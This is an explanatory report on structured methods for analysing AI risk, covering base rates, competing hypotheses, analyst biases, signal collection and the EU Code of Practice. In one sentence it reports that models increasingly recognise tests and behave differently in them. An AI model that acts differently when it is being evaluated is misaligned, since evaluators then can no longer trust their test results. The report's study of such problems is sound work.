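# Structured Methods in AI Risk Analysis: Signals, Scenarios, Matrices and Traceable Evidence

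## What structured risk analysis is, and why AI researchers use it

Structured risk analysis is the study of possible harms using written, step-by-step procedures, so that other people can inspect the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Most of the procedures come from intelligence services and safety engineering. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have adopted them because many of the harms that worry them are rare, new or yet to happen, so there are few statistics to work from.

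Researchers would like to know how much AI adds to the yearly damage from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is hard to estimate because the damage depends on four quantities: how many groups attack, how often each one attacks, how often an attack succeeds and how much a successful attack costs the victim. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that account for possible effects of AI on all four. Because the quantities multiply, the yearly damage would roughly double if AI raised each by a fifth. The researchers are trying to measure uplift, the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause harm that comes from using AI.

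Counting incidents gives an incomplete picture of AI's role in attacks. Incident reports often don't record which tools the attackers used, and the common registers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part even where other sources confirm it. Damage figures also vary widely from source to source. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, add that uplift, the difference between attacks with AI and attacks without it, will become harder to measure. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, data on attacks without it will become scarce. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare how they perform with and without a model.

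Test scores are easier to get. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can show that a model is able to find flaws in a program, but not how many criminals will use it that way, whom they will attack or how good the victims' defences are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Red teams, groups of evaluators who search a system for weaknesses, can adapt their search to the system, but finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

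The remaining option is to ask experts, who can give a number where no data exist. Analysts of nuclear safety and terrorism have long relied on them. But experts on AI risk are reading the same incident reports and test results as everyone else. Jackson and colleagues write that experts struggle to give informed judgments without some data to calibrate on, and that collecting their views properly is slow and open to bias.

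A benchmark provides some evidence of how often an attack might succeed, the incident record provides some evidence of frequency and cost, and experts can help with the links between them. Structured methods are mostly ways of combining this evidence while showing how the pieces connect. Weighing one kind of evidence against another in a principled way is still an open problem.

### Hazard, harm and risk

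A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to write malicious code. Harm is the resulting damage, such as deaths, injuries, money lost or a hospital that cannot treat patients. Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period, and severity is how bad the harm would be.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones and suits a company managing its own affairs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to Guide 51 for advanced AI because it offers more targeted guidance where the main aim is to protect human life and physical safety. This report uses the Guide 51 definition.

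The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 billion and a certain loss of €1 million both have an expected harm of €1 million. Few governments would treat the two alike, but the single figure doesn't distinguish them. The definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 avoids this problem by recording three things separately: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A scenario is a sequence of events leading from present conditions to a possible outcome.

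Touzet and colleagues base their account of risk modelling on the same idea. An analyst first lays out scenarios, each tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. When a scenario includes an adversary who intends the harm, this is usually called threat modelling. They argue that neither step is much use alone, because analysts who skip the scenarios tend to estimate whatever happens to be measurable, and decision-makers can't weigh one danger against another without estimates.

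A structured analytic technique is any written, step-by-step procedure that lays out an analyst's reasoning so others can inspect it. It doesn't have to produce a number. Jackson and colleagues note that building a risk model is useful even before anyone quantifies it, because the work exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence, and shows which steps an attacker would find hardest. In the standard sequence that Ziosi and colleagues follow (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation), the techniques are mainly used in identification and analysis. Deciding how much risk is acceptable comes later, and no technique can determine the answer.

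### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a relevant class of cases, before anyone considers the evidence of the particular case. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for moving from the base rate to a new probability once evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 per cent means one chance for and four against, so the odds are 1 to 4. The rule is:

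$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{evidence if it is false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose investigators want to know whether the gang behind a ransomware attack used a language model. In this invented example, 20 per cent of gangs in comparable attacks did, so the initial odds are 1 to 4. The gang's messages are in flawless Finnish, which gangs with a language model manage 90 per cent of the time and gangs without one 30 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. It is still more likely that the gang did not use a language model, even though the evidence fits the hypothesis very well.

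If the base rate had been 1 per cent, the same messages would have raised the probability only to about 3 per cent. This is why people argue so much about the choice of comparison class in AI risk. Analysts can draw on past cases of ransomware, but there is no obvious class of past cases for a pathogen that someone designs with an AI system's help, so two careful analysts can start from very different odds.

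The ratio also shows when evidence is useless. If both kinds of gang demand payment in cryptocurrency equally often, the ratio for that fact is 1 and the odds don't change, however well the fact fits the hypothesis. An analyst can multiply the odds by the ratio for each item of evidence only if the items are independent of each other, given whether the hypothesis is true. A second message in flawless Finnish from the same gang adds almost nothing, so multiplying by 3 again would count the same fact twice.

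### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer and the author of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), argued that analysts go wrong more often because of how people handle information than because they lack it. He developed procedures to counter this. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores evidence against rival explanations in a table. Such procedures gained official backing after two intelligence failures. US agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. Official inquiries criticised untested assumptions, and in 2004 Congress passed a reform law that called for analysts to use alternative analysis routinely and describe the quality of their sources honestly.

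Safety engineers knew their machines well but had almost no record of the accidents they feared most. So they broke each disaster into smaller failures that did have records, put a probability on each failure, and combined the probabilities. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a first fault through the safety systems that might stop it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both, according to Jackson and colleagues.

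Classical engineering methods are harder to apply to AI because they assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. People design a reactor part by part and know what each part does. A large language model's inner workings come from an optimisation process, and Touzet and colleagues point out that its developers have no complete blueprint of its logic. People also use the same model for thousands of different purposes. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that works within this limit. Assessors use a taxonomy of what an AI system can do and where it acts to trace paths to harm. They then report risk in broad bands and write down their assumptions, instead of deriving exact probabilities from failure records.

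### Official calls for structured methods

Official support for these methods is wide but mostly non-binding. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, is a list of research priorities with no legal force. It describes the aim of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm, names risk modelling among the research tasks, and calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area. The practical reason it gives is that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

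The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, has the broadest backing, with contributions from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe existing practice but make no specific policy recommendations, so the report cannot count as a demand for any method. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks rely on threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, though they define unacceptable risk differently.

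Only the European Union has tied structured risk modelling to a law with large fines, and the tie is indirect. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way.

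The Act itself is binding on all of them. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

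The Code's wording, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follows the order of a textbook risk analysis. Measure 2.2 has signatories develop scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify. Under Measure 3.1, they gather background information from sources such as incident databases, forecasts and expert panels. Measure 3.3 requires them to model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate its probability and severity.

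The Code does not specify which methods are state of the art. Its glossary defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as whatever providers accept as best at the time. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on either for AI risk modelling, so the definition gives providers little guidance. Measure 3.4 also allows rough estimates, and its examples of acceptable ones include a table entry reading "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. In practice, a provider chooses its method and must record why, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, likewise requires risk assessments and leaves most of the method unspecified.

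### The evidence dilemma

Governments and companies want these estimates before conclusive evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but serious harm may occur if they wait for conclusive data. Several companies faced this problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, even though the danger was unproven.

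Proof may be the wrong standard for acting on a risk. If a safeguard costs €10 million and would reliably prevent an attack costing €1 billion, it pays for itself once the probability of the attack passes 1 per cent. Someone who waits for near-certainty is applying a threshold almost a hundred times too high. This calculation omits some factors, such as the chance that the safeguard fails or that a hasty rule blocks a better one later. An honest estimate of the probability may also range from 0.5 to 5 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the safeguard is worth its cost. The analyst can still identify which assumption contributes most to that range and what observation would narrow it, so the official knows what to find out next.

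The main techniques differ in what an analyst has to bring to them and in what comes out.

| Technique | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Signal collection | Incident reports, test results, research, news | A log of signs that a risk is emerging or changing |
| Choice of indicators | An outcome of concern and the steps towards it | Observable events or measurements to watch for |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Rival explanations and items of evidence | The explanation with the least evidence against it |
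| Scenario building | Present conditions and a possible outcome | A described sequence of events joining them |
| Coverage matrix | Sets of categories, such as attackers and targets | A list of threats to consider |
| Rating matrix | A likelihood band and a severity band | A risk level |
| Fault and event trees | A failure or first fault, with probabilities for each step | The probability of each outcome |
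| Expert elicitation | Precise questions, background evidence and chosen experts | Combined numerical judgments with their uncertainty |

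## Models of how analysts think, and what structure is meant to correct

People who design structured techniques start from a view of where reasoning goes wrong. They often base it on a cognitive-process model, which describes the stages by which people turn information into a judgment. Three models recur in writing about analysis. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card divide the work into loops of gathering and interpreting information. Gary Klein describes people fitting facts into an explanation they already partly hold. Dual-process theories separate quick intuition from slow deliberation. For all three models, there is little evidence about working analysts.

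### Gathering and sensemaking

In their 2005 model, Pirolli and Card treat analysis as a kind of sensemaking. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), which they wrote with Russell and Stefik, describes sensemaking as searching for a representation, such as a table, map or timeline, and encoding data in it to answer a particular question. People switch between representations to save effort. For example, it is much quicker to find ransomware attacks that fell in the same week on a timeline than in a pile of reports.

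The 2005 model has six stages: sources, selected material, an evidence file, a schema, hypotheses and a report. Suppose an analyst has to find out whether criminals are using language models to attack hospitals. The sources are incident reports and posts on criminal forums, and the analyst selects those that look relevant. Individual facts from them, such as a ransom note in flawless Finnish, go into the evidence file. The schema arranges those facts, perhaps by date, gang and tool. The analyst then forms hypotheses, builds a case for one of them and writes the report.

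Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, groups analysts' work into two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for information, filter it, read it and extract what they need. In the sensemaking loop, they revise a mental model to fit the evidence as well as possible. They also work backwards. For example, an analyst who begins to suspect a particular gang may return to ransom notes that seemed irrelevant a week earlier.

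Pirolli calls the model "notional" and describes it as an approximate picture of what the researchers had seen across several analysts. His report draws on interviews with ten military analysts at the Naval Postgraduate School, who averaged ten years' experience. The first six had mostly supported operations within the next 24 hours, so the researchers rewrote their questions and interviewed four more who had worked on long-range national problems. Those four described one past assignment step by step from memory, and their accounts may well be tidier than the work was. The researchers found very few published studies of how analysts work, and they warned against generalising from one type of analyst to another.

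The rest of the project tested software for ACH, Heuer's table of evidence and rival explanations, and those tests don't show whether the six-stage model is right. Designers of visual-analysis software use the model widely, though it gives them little detail about how analysts work day to day. It is best read as a list of places where an error could enter. Nobody has shown that good analysts do, or should, go through the stages in order.

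### Data and frames

Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, published *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* with colleagues in 2007. A frame is a structure that explains the facts, such as a story, a map or a script for how certain events usually go. The schema comes after the evidence on the upward path of Pirolli and Card's model, but Klein puts the frame first because people need one to decide what counts as evidence. For example, a hospital security officer who is thinking about staff rotas assumes that a login at three in the morning is a nurse on the night shift. An officer who has just read about a break-in at another hospital may treat the same login as the first sign of an attack.

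According to Klein and his colleagues, a few key facts bring a frame to mind, and people then use the frame to look for more facts. When a new fact doesn't fit, they may explain it away, question the frame, compare the frame with another or replace it. They usually stop once the facts fit the frame. Experts reason in much the same way as novices but have more frames to draw on.

The theory grew out of interviews and case studies with practitioners such as firefighters, nurses and military officers. It draws on more real incidents than laboratory work tends to, but it is harder to test. Keeping a frame and abandoning it both count as sensemaking, so almost anything an analyst does is compatible with the theory.

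Other researchers reached a similar view in *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022), a model of how people analyse data in which schemas come "first and always". In this model, everyone brings unstated schemas from past experience, alongside the explicit schema in a dataset's documentation. For example, an incident database might have a column for the type of attack but none for the attacker's use of AI. Readers can see and criticise that explicit choice, but an analyst's unstated belief that skilled criminals write their own code may never come up. If Klein is right, a technique that begins with a blank table of hypotheses begins late, because a frame has already influenced which evidence the analyst collected.

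### Intuitive and deliberate thought

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous the dual-process account, which distinguishes quick, effortless thinking based on experience from slow, deliberate thinking. In an article for the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, the director of the country's National Intelligence Academy uses this distinction to justify structured techniques as tools for slowing thought down. The director adds that both kinds of thinking are open to bias, and that slowing down can reduce bias but not eliminate it.

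Psychologists built this account mainly from laboratory experiments using short questions with known right answers. Other laboratories have reproduced many of the individual effects, including anchoring. The division into two kinds of thinking is more controversial, because speed, effort and error don't always go together. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) asked people to answer reasoning problems under time pressure, and then again after reflection. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it the first time.

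Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn its patterns through practice and feedback. A fire commander sees many fires and soon finds out whether a guess was right. Someone estimating the chance that an AI system helps a novice make a pathogen has neither many cases to learn from nor quick feedback. This difference is a better argument for structure in AI risk analysis than the general claim that slow thinking beats fast thinking, though it doesn't show that any particular structure helps.

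### Six biases

A bias is an error that tends to go in one direction. *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) defines confirmation bias as the tendency to generate, select or remember information that confirms a hypothesis one already holds. Anchoring is starting from an initial estimate and adjusting it too little as new evidence arrives. For example, an analyst who first hears that AI has doubled ransomware damage may settle on an 80 per cent rise when the evidence supports 20 per cent.

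Availability bias is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, so that vivid or recent cases count for too much. Hindsight bias is the feeling that an event was obvious all along once it has happened. It makes past warnings look clearer, and past analysts more careless, than they were.

The other two biases concern probabilities. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more likely than the second. In the same way, "a gang uses AI to shut down a hospital" can sound more likely than "a gang shuts down a hospital".

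The unpacking effect occurs when people give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. Some estimates covered any attack, while others covered attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else separately. The two separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for any attack.

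Analysts face problems other than bias. For example, people can hold only a little information in mind at once, and Pirolli and colleagues list this among the limits that led Heuer to develop ACH. A written table helps with this limit even if it doesn't reduce the analyst's biases.

### Where the techniques fit

Each of the main techniques can be matched to the stage of Pirolli and Card's model where the error it is meant to correct is most likely to occur.

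| Stage | Technique | Error it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Coverage matrix | Looking only for threats that come easily to mind (availability bias) |
| Selected material | Signal collection, with written rules for what to keep | Keeping only the items that suit the expected answer (confirmation bias) |
| Evidence file | Indicators chosen in advance | Deciding after the event that a fact was an obvious warning (hindsight bias) |
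| Schema | Fault and event trees | Overlooking a step or a route to harm |
| Hypotheses | ACH | Seeking support for the first plausible explanation (confirmation bias) |
| Hypotheses | Scenario building | Assuming that present trends will continue |
| Report | Expert elicitation | Letting the first number anyone mentions pull the others towards it (anchoring) |
| Report | Rating matrix | Describing risks so loosely that nobody can compare them |

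Structured methods match the stages of analysis only loosely. A coverage matrix is also a schema, and an analyst can use indicators to decide between hypotheses. At almost any stage, analysts can add a key assumptions check, in which they write down what a conclusion depends on and question each item.

No technique in the table targets the conjunction fallacy or the unpacking effect, and some create the conditions for both. A tree splits an outcome into parts, and people tend to give parts too much probability. A scenario adds detail, which makes a story more convincing but less likely. Analysts can use arithmetic to correct these errors, by checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to no more than 100 per cent and that no detailed scenario is rated more probable than the general event that includes it.

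### Descriptions and rules

All three models describe how people reason, so a model is wrong if people don't behave as it predicts. The laws of probability are instead rules for reasoning well, and people who break them are making a mistake.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is a description. In their account, the probability someone gives a hypothesis depends on how much support comes to mind for it and for its alternative:

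$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Here *s* is the strength of support. It depends on how someone words the hypothesis, because a broad label such as "someone else" brings less to mind than a list of the people it covers. Suppose four gangs are equally plausible suspects for an attack and each has a support of 1. An analyst considering the first gang groups the other three as "someone else", which might have a support of 2 instead of 3. The first gang then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. If the analyst repeats this for each gang, the four probabilities add up to 133 per cent.

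The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, since exactly one gang did it. Support theory predicts that people will break this rule, and Mandel and colleagues found unpacking effects in working intelligence analysts, including those who had just learned ACH.

An analyst can therefore follow a good description of human thought at every stage and still reach a bad conclusion. In the case of the gang with the flawless Finnish, an analyst could find the message, file it, arrange it beside similar cases, form the hypothesis that the gang used AI and report that it probably did. But the probability is only 43 per cent once the base rate is included. None of Pirolli and Card's six stages requires a base rate, and Mandel and colleagues note that ACH doesn't either. Language-model pipelines built on the same stages will also lack this requirement unless developers add a step for it.

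### Opposed biases and random error

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that the designers of these techniques misunderstood both main kinds of error: bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and noise, which scatters them at random.

Many biases have an opposite. People can be overconfident or underconfident, and they can hold on to an old view too long or drop it too quickly. Trainers usually warn against only one of the two. Analysts who don't know which error they are making may make it worse by trying to correct it. Suppose that events analysts rate as 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time. If a course on overconfidence leads them to rate the same events as 60 per cent likely, the gap grows from 15 points to 25.

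Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work by Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Adjusting the forecasts afterward to make them more extreme removed much of the error. A general warning against overconfidence would have pushed these analysts the wrong way. People who assess AI risk may not be underconfident too, so someone should measure the direction of their error before trying to correct it.

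The second part of the critique concerns noise. Most structured techniques break one large judgment into many small ones. Chang and colleagues say nobody had tested whether this makes the result steadier, as the techniques' designers assume, and they suspect that it often doesn't. For example, the ransomware estimate from the previous section multiplies four quantities. If each is typically off by 20 per cent and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 40 per cent, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of quantities. An expert who could estimate the total directly to within 30 per cent would do better without the breakdown. Breaking the problem up helps only when people can judge the parts much more reliably than the whole.

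Vague instructions add more noise. ACH requires analysts to rate how "consistent" each piece of evidence is with each explanation, but Mandel and colleagues complain that it doesn't clearly define the word. One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, and another the probability of the explanation given the evidence. For the Finnish message, the first probability is 90 per cent and the second is 43 per cent, so two analysts could agree on every fact and still fill in the table differently.

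Whether a technique fixes the order of its steps may also matter. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) compared people working unaided, people using a technique with a set order, and people using a more flexible technique called TRACE. The flexible group produced the best reasoning. This suggests that some of the drawbacks of structure come from forcing people through a fixed sequence, and that a technique can guide them without doing so.

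Chang and colleagues' main complaint is that intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques without finding out whether they make analysis better or worse. They did not show that the techniques make it worse overall. Direct tests since then have covered only a few techniques. In one, by Mandel and colleagues, analysts using ACH were slightly less accurate than analysts left to their own methods.

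### RAND's review of intelligence papers

Two years before that critique, the American research organisation RAND studied what the techniques contributed to finished work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 papers from American intelligence agencies and found the techniques in only 18.

| Papers reviewed | Number | Used a technique |
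|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, from 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. The papers that didn't use them usually gave a single forecast in which present trends continued, and often left its assumptions unquestioned, though the reviewers still thought many of them incisive. The reviewers also judged the papers that used techniques somewhat better at separating assumptions from conclusions and at setting out an argument.

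The finding about outcomes is weakened by the fact that scenario building was the most common technique in the sample. A paper built around alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome, so the result follows partly from the choice of technique. Analysts may also have reserved techniques for questions suited to such methods. All the papers that used techniques dealt mainly with uncertain future events, and none tried to settle a factual question about the past or present. The reviewers did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. They presented the work as a pilot study and warned against applying its conclusions to intelligence papers in general.

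Artner and colleagues also found the logic sometimes hard to follow. In the set of 20, most papers with scenarios did not explain how the analysts arrived at them, so a reader couldn't tell a structured exercise from one person's hunch. Most also lacked concrete indicators that would show which scenario was becoming more likely. One CIA paper named two factors as decisive without explaining why they mattered more than others.

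The review also covered some discouraging research on devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the group's view. Academic studies found that it doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in their original view. Artner and colleagues recommended larger reviews and controlled experiments with groups of analysts. Artner said in 2022 that the intelligence agencies did not pay for a continuation.

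### What the defenders reply

Some defenders think the case for structure is strong enough without experiments. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to work. When people suggested in 2010 that researchers test ACH, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to show the value of starting with several hypotheses. This is a poor defence, because many medical treatments also seemed sensible until tests showed they didn't work, and Heuer himself taught analysts to distrust their first impressions.

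A better reply to critics is that structured techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University in London, argues in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that critics misunderstand what the techniques are for. He says a commander can judge how well a structured assessment holds up because its assumptions and rejected alternatives are written down. An expert's unexplained opinion may be a good story, but nobody can audit it. Gustafson expects the discipline to make catastrophic misjudgements less likely, even if accuracy improves only modestly.

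He suggests that rigorous structure may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when France and Germany did not. One case can't establish this, since the countries may also have had different information. The argument about auditing doesn't depend on this case. If a minister thinks an estimate of ransomware damage assumes too many attacks, a written model lets the minister change that number and see how the total changes.

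Defenders also stress the benefits for teamwork. Artner and colleagues point out that most experiments test individuals working alone, whereas the techniques are meant to help groups see where they agree and disagree. A table can show that two analysts who reach opposite conclusions differ over a single piece of evidence. But Pirolli reports a test of shared ACH software in which teams of people with different starting views showed less confirmation bias than teams whose members shared a view, but no less than people working alone.

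Time is a more practical objection. Many analysts told the RAND researchers that the techniques take too long, particularly for papers with short deadlines. Advocates answered that careful work at the start saves time later, when colleagues edit and approve the paper.

Transparency and accuracy can also support each other. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that analysts would make better judgments about the future if agencies integrated structured techniques and forecasting methods more closely. Forecasters state probabilities that can later be scored against events, and a structured record helps analysts find the step where a bad forecast went wrong. Gustafson likewise values the record because analysts can learn from the feedback it provides. This works well for ransomware, where analysts can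 compare a forecast with the following year's attacks. For an engineered pandemic, the feedback may never come, or may come only after the harm the analysis was meant to prevent.

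## Collecting signals and choosing indicators

A signal is an observation that someone takes as possible evidence that a risk is emerging or changing, such as a post on a criminal forum offering an AI tool for breaking into hospital computer systems. An indicator is an observable event or measurement that analysts choose in advance because it would be evidence that a given outcome is more or less likely. One example is the number of hospitals that report a break-in each month.

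Horizon scanning is an open-ended search for signals of developments that are not yet on any watch list. Scanners read widely, ask specialists what has surprised them and choose topics to study. Analysts who check a fixed list of indicators at regular intervals can compare one month with the next, but they will probably miss a threat that nobody thought of when they wrote the list. Scanners have a better chance of noticing it, though they also collect many false leads. Their work is hard to score because they rarely say in advance what would count as a success.

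Monitoring a fixed list of indicators and searching for new ones can support each other. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) discuss how agencies try to foresee wars and coups. They suggest using AI to watch a few countries of concern more closely, and also to cover the rest of the world and search old conflict data for patterns that analysts missed. Analysts can then add those patterns to the fixed list.

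### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Two months earlier, American codebreakers had translated a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of relevant signals but officials could not pick them out from the noise, the irrelevant and misleading information around them. Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too. Many signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which also took place, and others to an attack on the Soviet Union, which did not.

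The message about the harbour fitted both a plan to bomb the fleet and routine naval spying, so its likelihood ratio was modest, and it became an obvious warning only in hindsight. Officials also had not agreed on how to respond to a warning. When Washington warned the army commander in Hawaii in late November that war might be close, he prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could protect them, which made them easier to bomb.

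David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed with Wohlstetter in 1991. He argued that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the Americans had lacked the crucial information. Wohlstetter's view implies that a warning system needs better ways of sorting the information analysts already have, while Kahn's implies that it needs better sources, because no amount of sorting would have been enough.

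### From a question to a trigger

The procedure starts with a question that has a deadline and a checkable answer. For example, an analyst could replace "Is AI making cybercrime worse?" with "Will AI-assisted attacks force more European hospitals to turn patients away in 2027 than in 2026?" The analyst also has to write down what counts as AI-assisted so that the answer can be checked.

Next the analyst chooses sources, preferably ones that fail in different ways. Hospitals report break-ins to regulators but may not know what tools the attackers used. Security firms that clean up afterwards know more about the tools but see only their own clients' cases. Five newspapers that rely on the same agency story count as one source.

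The analyst then logs each observation with its source, the date of the event and the date of the report. The two dates need separate columns because a hospital may not discover a March break-in until October, and that break-in is not evidence that attacks increased in October. The analyst also records the observation ("the ransom note was in flawless Finnish") separately from the interpretation ("the gang used a language model"), so that someone else can reject the interpretation without discarding the observation.

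To remove duplicates, the analyst groups reports by the underlying event, using the victim, the date and the method of attack. Attaching the extra reports to one entry is better than deleting them, since they may contradict each other. To judge relevance, the analyst asks how likely the observation would be if the feared outcome were not approaching. The analyst judges separately how far to trust the source. Rejected items stay in the log with a reason, so a colleague can check whether the analyst discarded the inconvenient ones.

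Analysts usually find indicators by working backwards from the outcome through the steps that lead to it. Randolph Pherson, Heuer's co-author, has five tests for a good indicator. Analysts must be able to observe and collect it, it must measure what they think it measures, different people must record it the same way, it must stay comparable over time, and it should be unique to the outcome. Uniqueness is the hardest test to pass, because few observable events have only one possible cause.

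Finally, the analyst sets the level at which each indicator triggers a review and names the person who will do the review. The levels in this invented list for the hospital question would need checking against past data.

| Step towards the harm | Indicator | Level that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals obtain the tool | Forum sellers offer an AI agent that attacks networks without supervision | Three separate sellers in one month |
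| They use it on hospitals | Investigators recover such an agent's traces from a hospital network | One confirmed case |
| Attacks succeed more often | Hospitals turn patients away because of a cyberattack | 50 per cent above last year's monthly average, two months running |

Setting the levels in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome reading. It also prevents a worried analyst from treating any increase as the one that matters.

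### How much one indicator can prove

Suppose an indicator appears in 90 per cent of cases where an event is coming and in 10 per cent of cases where it is not, and that the event has a base rate of 2 per cent. Among 1,000 cases, the event is coming in 20, and the indicator appears in 18 of them. It also appears in 98 of the other 980. An analyst who sees the indicator is therefore looking at one of 116 cases, of which only 18 are real:

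$$P(\text{event if the indicator appears}) = \frac{18}{18 + 98} \approx 16\%$$

The indicator raises the probability of the event about eightfold, yet five alarms in six are false. Its absence is more conclusive, because the event follows in only 2 of the 884 cases without the indicator. The probability in those cases falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

In the same calculation, an indicator that caught every real case, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise the probability only to about 17 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise it to about 65 per cent. When an event is rare, an analyst should therefore look for indicators that seldom give false alarms, even if they miss some real cases.

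A second indicator with the same error rates would bring the probability to about 62 per cent, but only if the two were independent. Two news counts that draw on the same press releases are not independent. Jackson and colleagues describe using Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on each other, to update a risk estimate from benchmark scores, red-team exercises and incidents together. Experts still have to supply many of the probabilities in these networks.

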